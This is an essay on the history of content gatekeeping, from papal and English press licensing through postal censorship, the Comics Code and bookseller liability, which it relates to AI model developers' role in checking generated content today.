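# Where content safeguards go when anyone can produce: from the printing press to AI models

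## Where content can be checked, and by whom

A content safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from making, spreading or finding harmful or unlawful content. Examples include a state licence to print a book, a shop's refusal to stock a magazine, a video site's removal of a reported clip, and an AI image generator's refusal to draw a real person naked. Most safeguards depend on a gatekeeper, a party who did not create the content but can block it. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) traces the term to Kurt Lewin, who used it in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. Its other examples are librarians and booksellers, who choose which books to order and where to shelve them, and news editors, who choose which stories to run.

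The people who can check content have changed along with the tools for producing text and images. *Gatekeeping in the digital age*, from the Finnish public fund Sitra, describes how newspapers, radio and television lost much of their power over what the public sees, and how companies such as Google and Facebook became the new gatekeepers. Since 2022, companies that train generative AI models, which produce text, images or video on request, have become gatekeepers too.

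### The chain from tool to reader

Content passes through several hands between the person who makes it and the person who reads it. Anyone along the way who can refuse to cooperate can act as a check.

| Point in the chain | Who stands there | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Maker of a copier, program or AI model | A company trains its image model to decline requests for sexual pictures of real people |
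| Maker | Writer, artist or anyone else producing the work | A novelist cuts a passage that a lawyer thinks libellous |
| Publisher or printer | Publishing house, newspaper, print shop | A printer turns away a manuscript that could bring a prosecution |
| Distributor or host | Bookseller, carrier, online shop, website storing users' uploads | A site compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known banned files |
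| Payment | Card network, bank | A card network stops handling payments for a site that sells illegal images |
| Discovery | Search engine, catalogue, recommendation feed | A search engine drops a page from its results |
| Reader | Reader, parent, school | A parent switches on a filter on a child's phone |

Some of these points are chokepoints, which much content must pass and few parties control. Payment is one, because a handful of companies run the card networks and a seller they drop has trouble finding a substitute. At the reader's end, by contrast, each household decides for itself. One party can also stand at several points, or have its own content checked while checking other people's. Laidlaw mentions the blogger who must obey the blog provider's terms of service and also decides which comments appear under each post.

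For AI, the chain starts further back. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) list seven places where lawmakers can intervene: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that build applications on the models, enabling platforms, and end users. They warn that interventions become blunter further upstream. A chip maker cannot know whether a customer will use a processor for medical scans or forged photographs, but a website's operator can look at the photograph itself. Just Security, a law and policy forum, makes a related distinction between capability regulation, which limits what a system can do (for instance, by excluding material from its training data), and content regulation, which governs its outputs through removal, labels or lower ranking.

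### Before or after, by law or by choice

Prior vetting means checking content before anyone makes or publishes it, as when a censor reads a manuscript. After-the-fact liability means punishment or damages once the content is out, as with a libel judgment.

Vetting can prevent harm, but everyone has to go through it, including the great majority whose work is harmless, and wrong refusals are hard to notice because no reader sees the work. Liability leaves harmless work alone and lets a court judge the actual text. But it applies only after the victim has been harmed, and it needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. Many people who publish online can't be found and couldn't pay. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, gives this as the reason regulators turned to the companies that carry, host or index other people's content.

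Liability often leads to vetting. A bookseller who can be punished for stocking an obscene book, even unknowingly, will read the stock in advance or drop every doubtful title. The US Supreme Court struck down this kind of strict liability because it restricted what the public could read. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the same danger for online platforms, which may remove too much to stay safe.

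Notice and takedown is a compromise that requires a host to remove content after someone reports it. The rule suits a website, where the complaint concerns a particular file in a particular place, but it suits a generative model badly. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, points out that a notice to a generative service targets future outputs, which may differ from one another and resemble the protected work in different ways. Comparing outputs with a fingerprint of the work would solve only part of the problem.

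Some checks are required by law, while others depend on a company's own policy. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (real or synthetic sexual images of a person, shown without that person's consent) when they are notified of it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, has its own rules against sexual content made without consent, and the company decides how strictly to enforce them. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the site hosted models that broke those rules. In May 2026, a search of Hugging Face and Civitai, a similar site, for terms common among people who make such imagery returned over 29,000 models. The count is rough because the terms included ordinary words like "realistic" and "girl", which many harmless models would match.

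Private companies can also restrict content that the law cannot. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could chill parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects. The amendment restrains governments, so platforms can still ban the same videos. Laidlaw sees a drawback in this freedom, because private gatekeepers take on roles that normally belong to public bodies without the public-service duties that go with them.

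A business can't always tell whether a rule it must follow comes from a private company or from the law. *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators who require firms to write contracts that give the firms the right to inspect other businesses and punish violations. The inspected business sees only a contract term, even though the law requires it. The law can also impose duties other than paying damages. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), from the American digital-rights group CDT, separates liability for users' content from obligations to filter or block it, and argues that the threat of either makes companies less willing to host what people post.

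### What cheap production does to a gatekeeper

"Democratized production" means that making and publishing something takes less money and skill, so many more people can do it. Stratechery's essay *The AI Unbundling* divides the life of an idea into creation, substantiation (turning the idea into words or pictures), duplication, distribution and consumption. Writing let people receive an idea without the speaker present. The printing press made copies cheap, the internet made distribution nearly free, and AI models now take over substantiation. At each step the scarce part of the process changed, and so did the source of profits. Newspapers had earned more from their presses and delivery routes than from news, and they lost that income once anyone could distribute content.

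The scarce part of production is also a convenient place to check content, since whoever owns the only press in town sees everything the town prints. Citron and Richards recall in *Four Principles for Digital Expression (You Won't Believe #3!)* that the US Supreme Court praised the internet in 1997 for letting anyone become a town crier without the permission of powerful entities. Many of those entities had been checking content. The skill needed to produce content has since fallen much further. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) observe in *Deepfake Liability* that even young children can now inflict significant harm with generative AI.

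When anyone can produce content, a gatekeeper who once saw a few works may see far too many, or none. Suppose a publisher employs five readers who each check 20 works a day. If 100 works arrive a day, the readers can check them all. If 10,000 arrive, they can check only 1%, and checking them all would take 500 readers. If authors publish without the firm, the five readers have nothing to check.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 works are harmful. The publisher could check a random sample, but a sample of 100 works would contain only one harmful work on average. It could also use a classifier, a program that labels each work as allowed or not. Say the classifier catches 90 of the harmful works and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 585 works a day, 495 of them harmless, which would take the staff nearly six days to read. The publisher would have to hire more readers, or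 act on the program's labels without review and accept the errors. It could instead have staff read only the works that draw complaints, but this fails when the only people who see a work are people who wanted it. The remaining options are to limit how much each author may submit or to move the check to someone else.

arXiv, a free repository where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, has done both. Its moderators are volunteers who look at scholarly standards more than at harm, but their arithmetic is the same. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, the last batch bringing almost 9,000 support tickets with it. Before AI tools, Boboris explained, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the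 few who went far beyond it. Slowness had been doing part of the gatekeeping for free. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

It had already moved part of the check elsewhere by requiring review articles and position papers to go through peer review first. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record each month.

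### When the law should make someone a gatekeeper

Publishers and repositories choose their own checks, but requiring someone who has done nothing wrong to check content is harder to justify. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Kraakman was thinking of lawyers and accountants, without whose help many corporate frauds would fail, but Zittrain found the framework suited many disputes about the internet. The framework has four conditions.

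1. Direct penalties fail. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable punishment of the wrongdoers deters it. Where the author of a libel has a known address and money, the victim can sue the author and leave the bookshop alone.
2. Private incentives fall short. A shop that fears for its reputation may already refuse the worst material, in which case a legal duty adds paperwork and little else.
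3. The gatekeeper can and will block the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other routes the market offers them. arXiv's cap has a hole of this kind. It binds the person who submits a paper and not the co-authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Zittrain's example is the file-sharing company Grokster, which lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 and closed. Its program went on working on users' computers.
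4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The five readers meet this condition at 100 works a day and fail it at 10,000, so a duty that was sensible when lawmakers wrote it can stop being so without any change in the law.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as customers whose lawful orders a nervous shopkeeper refuses. That cost depends on what the gatekeeper has to do. In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman's article, a gatekeeper can be a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities; a bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds; or a chaperone, who watches over a client through a long relationship. Publishers who edit their authors are already close to chaperones. A website where millions of strangers post can perhaps act as a bouncer by removing messages that draw complaints.

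*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017), which discusses banks, law firms and accountants, argues that such liability is justified only where, combined with direct penalties, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Policymakers can rarely show that. Gatekeepers also depend on their clients' money and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. When several of them work on one transaction, they can miss misconduct that falls outside each one's role. A host that earns money from its uploaders has a similar conflict of interest, and misconduct can also go unchecked between the many intermediaries that connect a tool to a reader.

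In 2006 Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software makers, because they can change connected programs long after users install them. He advised against this because he feared that a brief panic could lead to lasting controls. AI developers have this kind of control when they run a hosted model, because it sits on their computers and every request passes through them. They give up most of that control when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Vetting may have spread to more places as the tools changed, with distributors still doing their own, rather than passing from printers and publishers to model developers.

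## Licensing the press, 1450–1695

European printers began using movable type around 1450, and within thirty years popes were trying to control what they printed. Suppressing a handwritten book had meant tracking down a few copies. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, quotes an anonymous verse about how a printer could produce more in one day than one man could write in a year.

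*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2023) traces the first papal rules to requests from German bishops. In 1479 Sixtus IV let the rector of the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Innocent VIII issued the first general rules on printing in 1487. Leo X went further in 1515 and, according to the University of Notre Dame, insisted that Roman officials examine new works before they went to a printer. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* explains that the Church came to call this prior examination *censura praevia* and the banning of a published book *censura repressiva*.

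### The Catholic Index

Many printers ignored the early rules. After Martin Luther's break with Rome, Catholic authorities began publishing lists of works that nobody was allowed to print or read. The University of Paris issued the first formal Index of forbidden books in 1544, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546. Venice, Rome and the Spanish and Portuguese inquisitions soon had their own. The Roman Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were condemned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and in 1564 a papal commission published a revised list with rules on the control of printing. The Church kept up the Index until 1966, when it held more than four thousand titles, according to EBSCO's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*.

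The Roman list of prohibited books needed local enforcement. The press in Venice had faced very little censorship before 1547, according to *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* by Comino, Galasso and Graziano. Officials there later inspected books at the customs house, in shops and in storehouses, fined people who held prohibited volumes, and burned the books. France and most of Germany did not accept the list.

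Becker and colleagues measured what the lists did to printing. They matched 2,118 indexed authors against a catalogue of 709,986 editions from 1452 to 1650 and found that these authors had a hand in 13.5% of them. For each Index they took the cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it, and looked at whether printers in each city published each author, decade by decade, for up to thirty years on either side. They kept only authors and cities with at least 25 editions. The estimate comes from this equation:

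$$y_{ait} = \beta\,(\text{index}_a \times \text{post}_t) + X_{it}\gamma + \nu_i + \mu_a + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{ait}$$

Here *y* is 1 if printers in city *i* published author *a* in decade *t*, and 0 otherwise. The term *index* is 1 for authors on the list, and *post* is 1 for the decades after the list came out. *X* holds controls such as the city's total output. The next three terms absorb lasting differences between cities, authors and decades, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the change in the chance of publication among listed authors minus the change among all others. If a listed author's chance of finding a printer in a city fell from 8% to 4% after the list appeared, while an unlisted author's fell from 5% to 4%, β would be minus three percentage points.

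The Paris Index lowered the probability that a city printed a listed author in a given decade by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. Becker and colleagues describe this as a 23% drop, which implies a starting probability of about 6.5%. The introduction to the same draft gives a far larger figure, a fall of more than two-thirds in the number of books. The 23% is safer, because the effect on the number of editions was statistically significant over all three time spans (ten, twenty and thirty years) only for Venice, Parma and Munich. The effect on whether a city printed an author at all held over all three spans for Paris, Louvain, Venice and Parma. It did not appear over any span for Portugal, and in Spain it appeared only over the two longer spans and from a very low base, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had been pursuing authors and printers before any list existed.

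The study counts every indexed author as wholly banned, although about a third had only some works listed, so lawful reprints may make the effect look smaller than it was. But a city that issued an Index was probably also putting pressure on its printers in other ways, and the equation can't fully separate the list's effect from the effect of that pressure.

Some printing moved from Paris to Lyon, Montpellier and Holland, where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) reports that compliance with a list of banned books weakened with distance from the city that issued it, either because printers further away had not heard of the list or because nobody made them obey it. German cities that defied the Index also attracted more famous people, judging by where those people were born and died, though they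 may have come for other reasons.

Authors also adjusted to censorship. *Censura praevia* and the Index could stop books that had been written, but the larger loss may have been books that nobody wrote. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* models the choices of members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. It estimates that censorship reduced the amount the average scholar published by 43%, and attributes half of that reduction to scholars choosing safer work.

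### The English bargain

In England, Henry VIII also drew up a list of forbidden books in 1529, and in 1538 he required the Privy Council or its deputies to examine and license every book, according to Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law*. But the English system came to depend on the printing trade itself.

In 1557 Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. From then on only its members, or people with a royal patent, could print for sale in England. According to *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008), a member who wanted to print a work had to get a licence from the company's wardens and enter the work in its register, which gave that member the exclusive right to print it. The company's Court of Assistants could fine offenders. In December 1557 the company fined Robert Caley four shillings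 for printing a book without the wardens' licence.

The wardens' licence protected property, and in 1559 Elizabeth I gave a church commission the separate job of approving content. Many historians have read the charter as a censorship measure because its preamble promises a remedy for heretical and seditious books, but Deazley gives reasons for doubt. The stationers had asked Henry VIII for a charter in 1542, long before Mary's troubles with Protestant books. A year after granting the charter, Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books smuggled in from abroad or printed secretly at home. Elizabeth, a Protestant, then confirmed it with its commitment to Catholic doctrine intact. The historian John Feather regards the charter as a routine grant that the guild had sought. Elizabeth's government censored mostly through treason statutes and royal proclamations against particular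 texts.

Robertson gives censorship more weight. He cites a letter of 1583 in which two wardens of the Stationers' Company told the bishop of London that the company had obtained its charter because of disorders in printing. They were asking him to stop a rival press at Cambridge, so they had a motive to sound public-spirited. Robertson thinks it matters little who proposed the charter, because the stationers gained a monopoly and the Crown gained a trade concentrated in London, where officials could watch it. That seems right, since later governments could build a licensing system on the charter even if it began as a trade privilege.

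They did so in stages.

| Measure | Who could print | Who approved the text | What went in the register | Who could search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 1557 | Company members and holders of royal patents | Nobody under the charter; a church commission from 1559 | Members' titles, as proof of ownership | The company, mainly to protect its trade |
| Star Chamber decree, 1637 | A limited number of master printers, each with a limited number of presses | Official licensers | Every work, as well as the licence | The company's master and wardens |
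| Licensing Order, 1643 | No fixed number, but private presses were illegal | Licensers whom Parliament appointed | Every work, as well as the licence | Company officers and agents of Parliament |
| Licensing Act, 1662 | Twenty master printers, plus the king's and the universities' printers | Judges, ministers, heralds or bishops, according to subject | Every work, with its preface and other additions | Royal messengers with a warrant, or company officers with a constable |

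A 1637 decree of Star Chamber, a court under the monarch's control, barred anyone from making, selling or possessing presses and type without special permission, according to the Grolier Club's *A decree of Starre-Chamber concerning printing*. The decree also required importers to give a catalogue of their books to the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London, and allowed them to open the packs only under supervision, according to Primary Sources on Copyright.

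Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, and newsbooks, the first English newspapers, multiplied within weeks. In June 1643 Parliament imposed its own controls through a Licensing Order, reproduced in British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*. Parliament complained that there were so many "private Printing Presses in corners" that no effort could find them all. It let searchers break open doors and locks, arrest authors as well as printers, and carry illegal presses to the company's hall to be wrecked. It appointed twelve licensers for books of divinity alone, and British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* lists them. John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

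The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* set out the fullest version of the licensing system. A bookseller had to take the manuscript of a new history of England to a licenser acting for one of the Secretaries of State. Law books went to a senior judge, and books on most other subjects went to the archbishop or the bishop. The licenser could demand two copies of an English work. He signed one to certify that it contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church, the government or good morals, and kept the other to prevent later changes to the text. The bookseller then had to enter the book in the register and find a lawful printer, who had posted a £300 bond not to print anything unlicensed and was limited to two presses, or three if he had held high office in the company. The printed book had to carry the licence at the front and the printer's name.

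Parliament tried to close off the alternatives to licensed printing. Carpenters, smiths and type founders had to notify the company before making any part of a press or casting type, as did landlords before letting a room for printing. English-language books from abroad were forfeited. Parliament believed that unemployed journeymen did much of the secret printing, so it required master printers to give them work and threatened journeymen who refused it with three months in prison. Printers who broke the Act were barred from the trade for three years, and for life after a second offence.

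### Stationers as enforcers

The company's members knew who owned presses and whose work a page resembled, which is the knowledge a gatekeeper needs, but they also had reasons not to use it. Parliament's 1643 preamble describes stationers who, in revenge for being reported, pirated the books of colleagues serving as Parliament's agents. That year Henry Parker told Parliament on the company's behalf that its members lacked both the authority and the "true encouragement" to enforce the rules. Robertson takes "encouragement" to mean money, particularly from the monopoly that had broken down during the war.

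A ban could also raise a book's price. After the Commons ordered the burning of Sir Edward Dering's speeches in 1642, a Kent gentleman complained that a book he could have bought for 14 pence the night before now cost more than a crown (60 pence). In 1668 Samuel Pepys paid 24 shillings for a second-hand copy of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which had sold for 8 shillings before the bishops stopped its reprinting. Stationers paid printers extra for unlicensed work.

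Some wardens profited directly. Samuel Mearne's agents seized 1,500 copies of *A Treatise of Baptism* from the dissenting bookseller Francis Smith. Mearne eventually gave most of them to the bishop of London, but he seems to have kept some for himself and his friends. Two of his favourites soon had the book reprinted, with Smith's name on it in case the authorities noticed.

Sir Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II made Surveyor of the Press in 1663, concluded that the stationers were the main obstacle to control. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) shows how the Crown moved responsibility away from them, first by giving royal messengers the power to search and then by putting L'Estrange in charge. He used spies within the Stationers' Company and occasionally went undercover. In 1678 he made the company keep a daily record of unlicensed books and their printers, which he could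 inspect whenever he liked. The stationers are an early case of the conflict of interest that Tuch finds in modern gatekeepers, and the government responded by appointing another gatekeeper to oversee them.

### How much the licensers caught

Official approval was rare at first. Deazley reports that W. W. Greg found an official licence recorded in about 50 of the register's 1,600 entries from 1557 to 1571, or 3%. Cyndia Clegg found the same share in the 1560s, then 7% in the 1570s and 42% in the 1580s. Stationers seem to have thought that only religious, political and foreign works needed approval. Greg estimated that printers entered only 60% to 70% of London books in the register from 1576 to 1640, and Clegg put the share below 60% in the 1580s. If both of Clegg's figures for the 1580s are right, at most a quarter of books from that decade have a recorded licence.

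No such figure exists for the decades after 1662 because, as Robertson explains, the register is too poor a guide. Some stationers skipped the entry to save the four-pence fee, somebody tore leaves out of the book in the 1690s, and legal printers in Oxford, Cambridge and York did not have to register. In 1676 at least 148 books carried genuine licences but are missing from the register. In any case, the government rarely pursued a harmless book for lacking a licence. It used the missing licence as an easy charge against books it disliked for other reasons.

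Historians have counted the books that drew official suspicion. D. F. McKenzie found about 400 suspect items among some 100,000 titles from 1641 to 1700, or 0.4%, and concluded that fear of the courts hardly affected the trade. Robertson searched more records and counted at least 2,500 among about 90,600 surviving titles, or nearly 2.8%. His figure is better because McKenzie relied on incomplete indexes and seems to have counted a banned work once however many editions it had. The royalist *Eikon Basilike*, purportedly by Charles I, had 38 English editions in 1649 alone. After a vigorous search for its printers, only four more editions appeared in Britain between 1650 and 1660.

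Neither percentage includes works that people decided not to print. Thomas Delaune and his family died in jail after he was convicted for a book defending nonconformists, and cases like his must have discouraged others. Robertson tries to estimate the effect from output. The press produced an average of 992 titles a year from 1662 to 1679, 1,536 from 1691 to 1694, and 1,896 from 1695 to 1700, after licensing ended. The last rise, of 23%, fits his argument. But output had already grown by 55% between the first two periods, and the Act was in force during both, so politics and demand must explain a good part of the growth.

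These numbers also show that the licensers were not short of time. In the 1660s and 1670s they faced roughly three titles a day, spread over several offices, and unchanged reprints needed no new licence. Licensing was weak because printers evaded it. London had about 45 printing houses in 1695, more than twice the number of master printers that the Act allowed. Other printers worked in secret. *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (2023), a paper on identifying printers from damage to their metal type, estimates that printers left their names off about 25% of known books and pamphlets from the mid-1400s to the end of the 1700s. Some of these printers were hiding piracy rather than forbidden opinions.

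### The lapse of 1695

The Licensing Act was temporary, and Parliament let it expire in 1679 before reviving it in 1685. When it came up for renewal again in 1695, the House of Commons dropped it. The Lords put it back, the Commons sent them a list of objections, and on 18 April the Lords agreed to let it lapse. Pre-publication vetting of the English press ended that May.

The Commons' objections, as Deazley summarises them, were mostly about the company, which restrained trade and held a monopoly on the Latin classics, and had little to do with free speech. The Commons also observed that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the ordinary law could already punish treasonable writers. Edward Clarke, the member who presented the objections, had corresponded for years with the philosopher John Locke, who had much the same grievances. Locke called the stationers "lazy" and "ignorant" and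 blamed them for expensive, badly printed editions. He also objected to a power to search any house on suspicion.

Free Speech History's *1695* presents Locke as a critic of monopoly and searches rather than a champion of the free press, but the passage it quotes applies to licensing no matter who runs it. Locke saw no reason why a man should not have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer for unlawful printing as he would for unlawful speech. He argued that gagging someone because he might talk heresy was like chaining him because he might be violent, and that the same reasoning would end with everyone under suspicion in prison.

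Locke's rule works only if the authorities can find someone to hold responsible. The 1662 Act required printers to put their names on their work, but that requirement expired along with licensing, just as the government came to depend on prosecuting people after publication.

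## Printers, booksellers and the post, 1695–1970s

When licensing lapsed in 1695, nobody could be sure it would not return. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, counts nine press bills between that May and 1710. None passed the Commons, and only one would have revived the Licensing Act. A milder bill of November 1695 would have let printers skip the licence if they handed each sheet to the licenser as it came off the press. It would also have let printers set up in York, Bristol and Norwich if they registered with the mayor or the bishop. The Stationers' Company, the Church and the Crown each disliked something in the bill, and it failed.

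Meanwhile the printing trade grew. London's presses rose from 50 in 1695 to 150 in 1705, though the first figure is so close to the number of printing houses that it may count businesses rather than machines. A printer was at work in Bristol in the month the Act expired, and others followed in Shrewsbury and Exeter. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but by the end of 1695 it had three widely read rivals. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week, or about 2.3 million a year. History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century* puts the number printed in England at fewer than a million in 1690 and 14 million in 1780. The historian Hannah Barker counts probably twelve London papers in 1712, eighteen by the middle of the century and 23 in 1790, fourteen of them dailies.

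A few clerks could have read fourteen dailies each morning, so volume alone did not rule out vetting them before publication. The delay would have been a bigger problem, since old news is worth little.

### Prosecuting whoever was within reach

Governments now relied mainly on the charge of seditious libel, the crime of publishing words that might bring the king, his ministers or the government into disrepute. *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech* traces the offence to Star Chamber, whose precedents Lord Chief Justice Holt adopted after the Revolution of 1688 and Lord Chief Justice Mansfield later revised. Truth was no defence. The jury decided only whether the defendant had published the words and whom they referred to, and the judge decided whether they were libellous, until Fox's Libel Act of 1792 let juries decide that too.

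Authors could write anonymously, but printers and booksellers were easier to find because they had heavy equipment and shops on the street. In 1763 the government issued a warrant against the unnamed authors, printers and publishers of issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a paper that had attacked the king's speech. Messengers arrested 49 people, including a printer who had nothing to do with the issue. The real publisher and printer then identified the author as John Wilkes, a member of Parliament.

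The government never identified "Junius", whose open letter to George III appeared in a London newspaper in 1769, so it prosecuted people who had printed or sold the letter. The jury that tried the newspaper's printer, Henry Woodfall, returned a verdict too ambiguous to use. Other juries acquitted John Miller, who had reprinted the letter, and convicted John Almon, whose bookshop had sold a magazine containing it. The judge, Lord Mansfield, treated a sale by a shop assistant as evidence that the owner had published the work, unless the owner proved otherwise. Parliament did not clearly give such owners a defence until 1843, when it allowed them to show that the work was published without their knowledge or consent and through no lack of care.

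Parliament also filled the gap left by the end of licensing. From 1799, during the scare over the French Revolution, it required printers to register their presses and put their names and addresses on their work.

Taxes put pressure on newspapers without officials having to read them. The Stamp Act of 1712 charged a penny on each whole newspaper sheet, a halfpenny on a half sheet and a shilling on each advertisement, according to Gloucestershire County Council. Publishers responded by using bigger sheets. Some also used more than one sheet and registered their papers as pamphlets, which were taxed less, until Parliament closed that loophole in 1725. According to Fleet Street Heritage, the duty had reached two pence by about 1789 and rose to four pence after the Napoleonic wars, as ministers grew worried about radical papers.

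The flat duty fell hardest on the cheapest papers, the ones poor readers could afford. In the 1830s Henry Hetherington openly and illegally sold his *Poor Man's Guardian* without the stamp. Magistrates jailed hundreds of people for selling it and other unstamped papers. Many were street vendors with no say over the contents. Parliament cut the duty to a penny in 1836 and abolished it in 1855.

### The post and the customs house

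In the United States, publishers who wanted readers across the continent had to use the post, which gave the federal government a means of control that no English official had possessed. The Comstock Act of March 1873 made it a crime to mail obscene books and pictures, contraceptives, or information about where to get them, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour for each offence. Its promoter, Anthony Comstock, became a special agent of the Post Office and ordered goods under false names to catch the people who sent them.

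The Supreme Court ruled in 1878 that postal officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, which left newspapers, magazines and circulars as the easiest mail to inspect. An official could declare a magazine issue unmailable and stop it long before any judge looked at it. In 1914 the Post Office did this to several issues of Margaret Sanger's *The Woman Rebel*, which argued for birth control.

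Customs officers had similar power at the ports, where they could seize imported books as obscene. After 1930 a disputed seizure had to go to a federal court. Random House used that rule to get a court decision on James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which American publishers had avoided since a New York court convicted two magazine editors for printing part of it. In 1932 the firm arranged for a copy to arrive from Europe and made sure customs seized it. Judge John Woolsey ruled in December 1933 that the book was not obscene, and Random House published its edition the next month.

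Random House could justify the legal expense because it stood to sell the book nationwide. *Esquire* magazine had even more at stake in 1943, when the Postmaster General withdrew its cheap postal rate, worth about $500,000 a year. It sued, and in 1946 the Supreme Court held that the law gave the Postmaster General no power to decide which magazines deserved the rate. A small seller who had lost one parcel would rarely have sued.

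Congress removed contraception from the Comstock Act in 1971, after the Supreme Court had begun to limit the Post Office in other ways. *Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006), a study of how governments use intermediaries to suppress speech, cites two of these rulings. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that had officials hold certain foreign mail until the addressee asked for it. In 1971 it struck down a law that let the Postmaster General, without going to court, return letters addressed to people he judged to be selling obscene material and refuse to pay their money orders.

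### The comics seal

In 1954, after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, most of the large comic book publishers set up a private check on their own work. They formed an association and adopted the Comics Code. The association's staff examined pages before printing, as the licensers had once examined manuscripts, and approved comics carried a seal on the cover. The Code banned vampires, werewolves and zombies, as well as the words "horror" and "terror" in titles, and required that good defeat evil.

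The association could not fine anyone. The Code worked because wholesalers, who supplied the newsstands and drugstores, refused comics without the seal. William Gaines, who published *Tales from the Crypt*, stayed out at first but joined after wholesalers sent back bundles of his next comics. He later gave up comic books and kept *Mad*, which had become a magazine and so fell outside the Code.

Dell, which published the Disney comics, never joined the association. Wholesalers carried its comics without the seal because they sold well and parents seldom complained about them. In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* about drug abuse after the Code's administrator refused them the seal. They reached the newsstands anyway, and the association relaxed the Code that year.

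Courts had no First Amendment ground for striking down the Code, since the publishers had made the rules themselves. Officials still took an interest in it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* has a photograph of Texas's attorney general discussing the Code with its first administrator, Charles Murphy, in November 1954.

### The bookseller who had not read the book

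A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop that sold books, a poolroom, a public toilet or a place that sold ice cream. Unlike California's obscenity law, the ordinance did not require proof that the seller knew what the book contained. In 1956 a court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail for stocking a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on *Smith v. California*, he had never read it.

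In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking a novel deemed obscene. Justice William Brennan assumed for the sake of argument that the novel was obscene, and so outside the First Amendment. But he reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he had not read would tend to sell only books he had inspected. Because one person can read only so much, the public would lose access to lawful books that the state could not have banned directly. Brennan called the result a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

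The city compared its ordinance to food laws, which can punish a grocer for selling bad food even if he was careful. Brennan accepted that a state could make grocers the strictest censors of their goods, but said the Constitution protects the circulation of books. The city also warned that booksellers would lie about what they knew. Brennan replied that a prosecutor did not need a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the book, because a jury could infer knowledge from the circumstances.

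The ruling was narrow and did not settle how much a bookseller had to know, whether an honest mistake about obscenity was an excuse, or when a state could require a seller to investigate. The Court admitted that any obscenity law would make booksellers somewhat cautious. Justice Hugo Black agreed that Smith should go free but thought the Court's reasoning would do little for the press. If knowledge was as easy to prove as Brennan suggested, he wrote, legislators could add a few words to their old laws and go on convicting booksellers.

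Black was right that the rule gives booksellers little protection. It also rewards them for not checking their books, because a bookseller who knows nothing is safe. Anyone can take that safety away by telling him that a particular book may be obscene, even if the warning is wrong.

### The wholesaler in Rhode Island

In Rhode Island, the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent such warnings. Its members voted on which publications were "objectionable" for readers under 18, wrote to the distributors and sent the lists to local police. By January 1960 it had listed 108 titles. Most were issues of magazines such as *Playboy*, but the list also included the paperback of *Peyton Place* and some horror comics.

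Max Silverstein & Sons was the exclusive wholesaler in most of the state for four New York paperback publishers. The commission sent it at least 35 notices, asking for its "cooperation" and usually reminding it that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. After each notice the firm stopped filling orders for the listed publications, sent its staff to collect unsold copies from the shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what it had done. Silverstein testified that he complied "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action".

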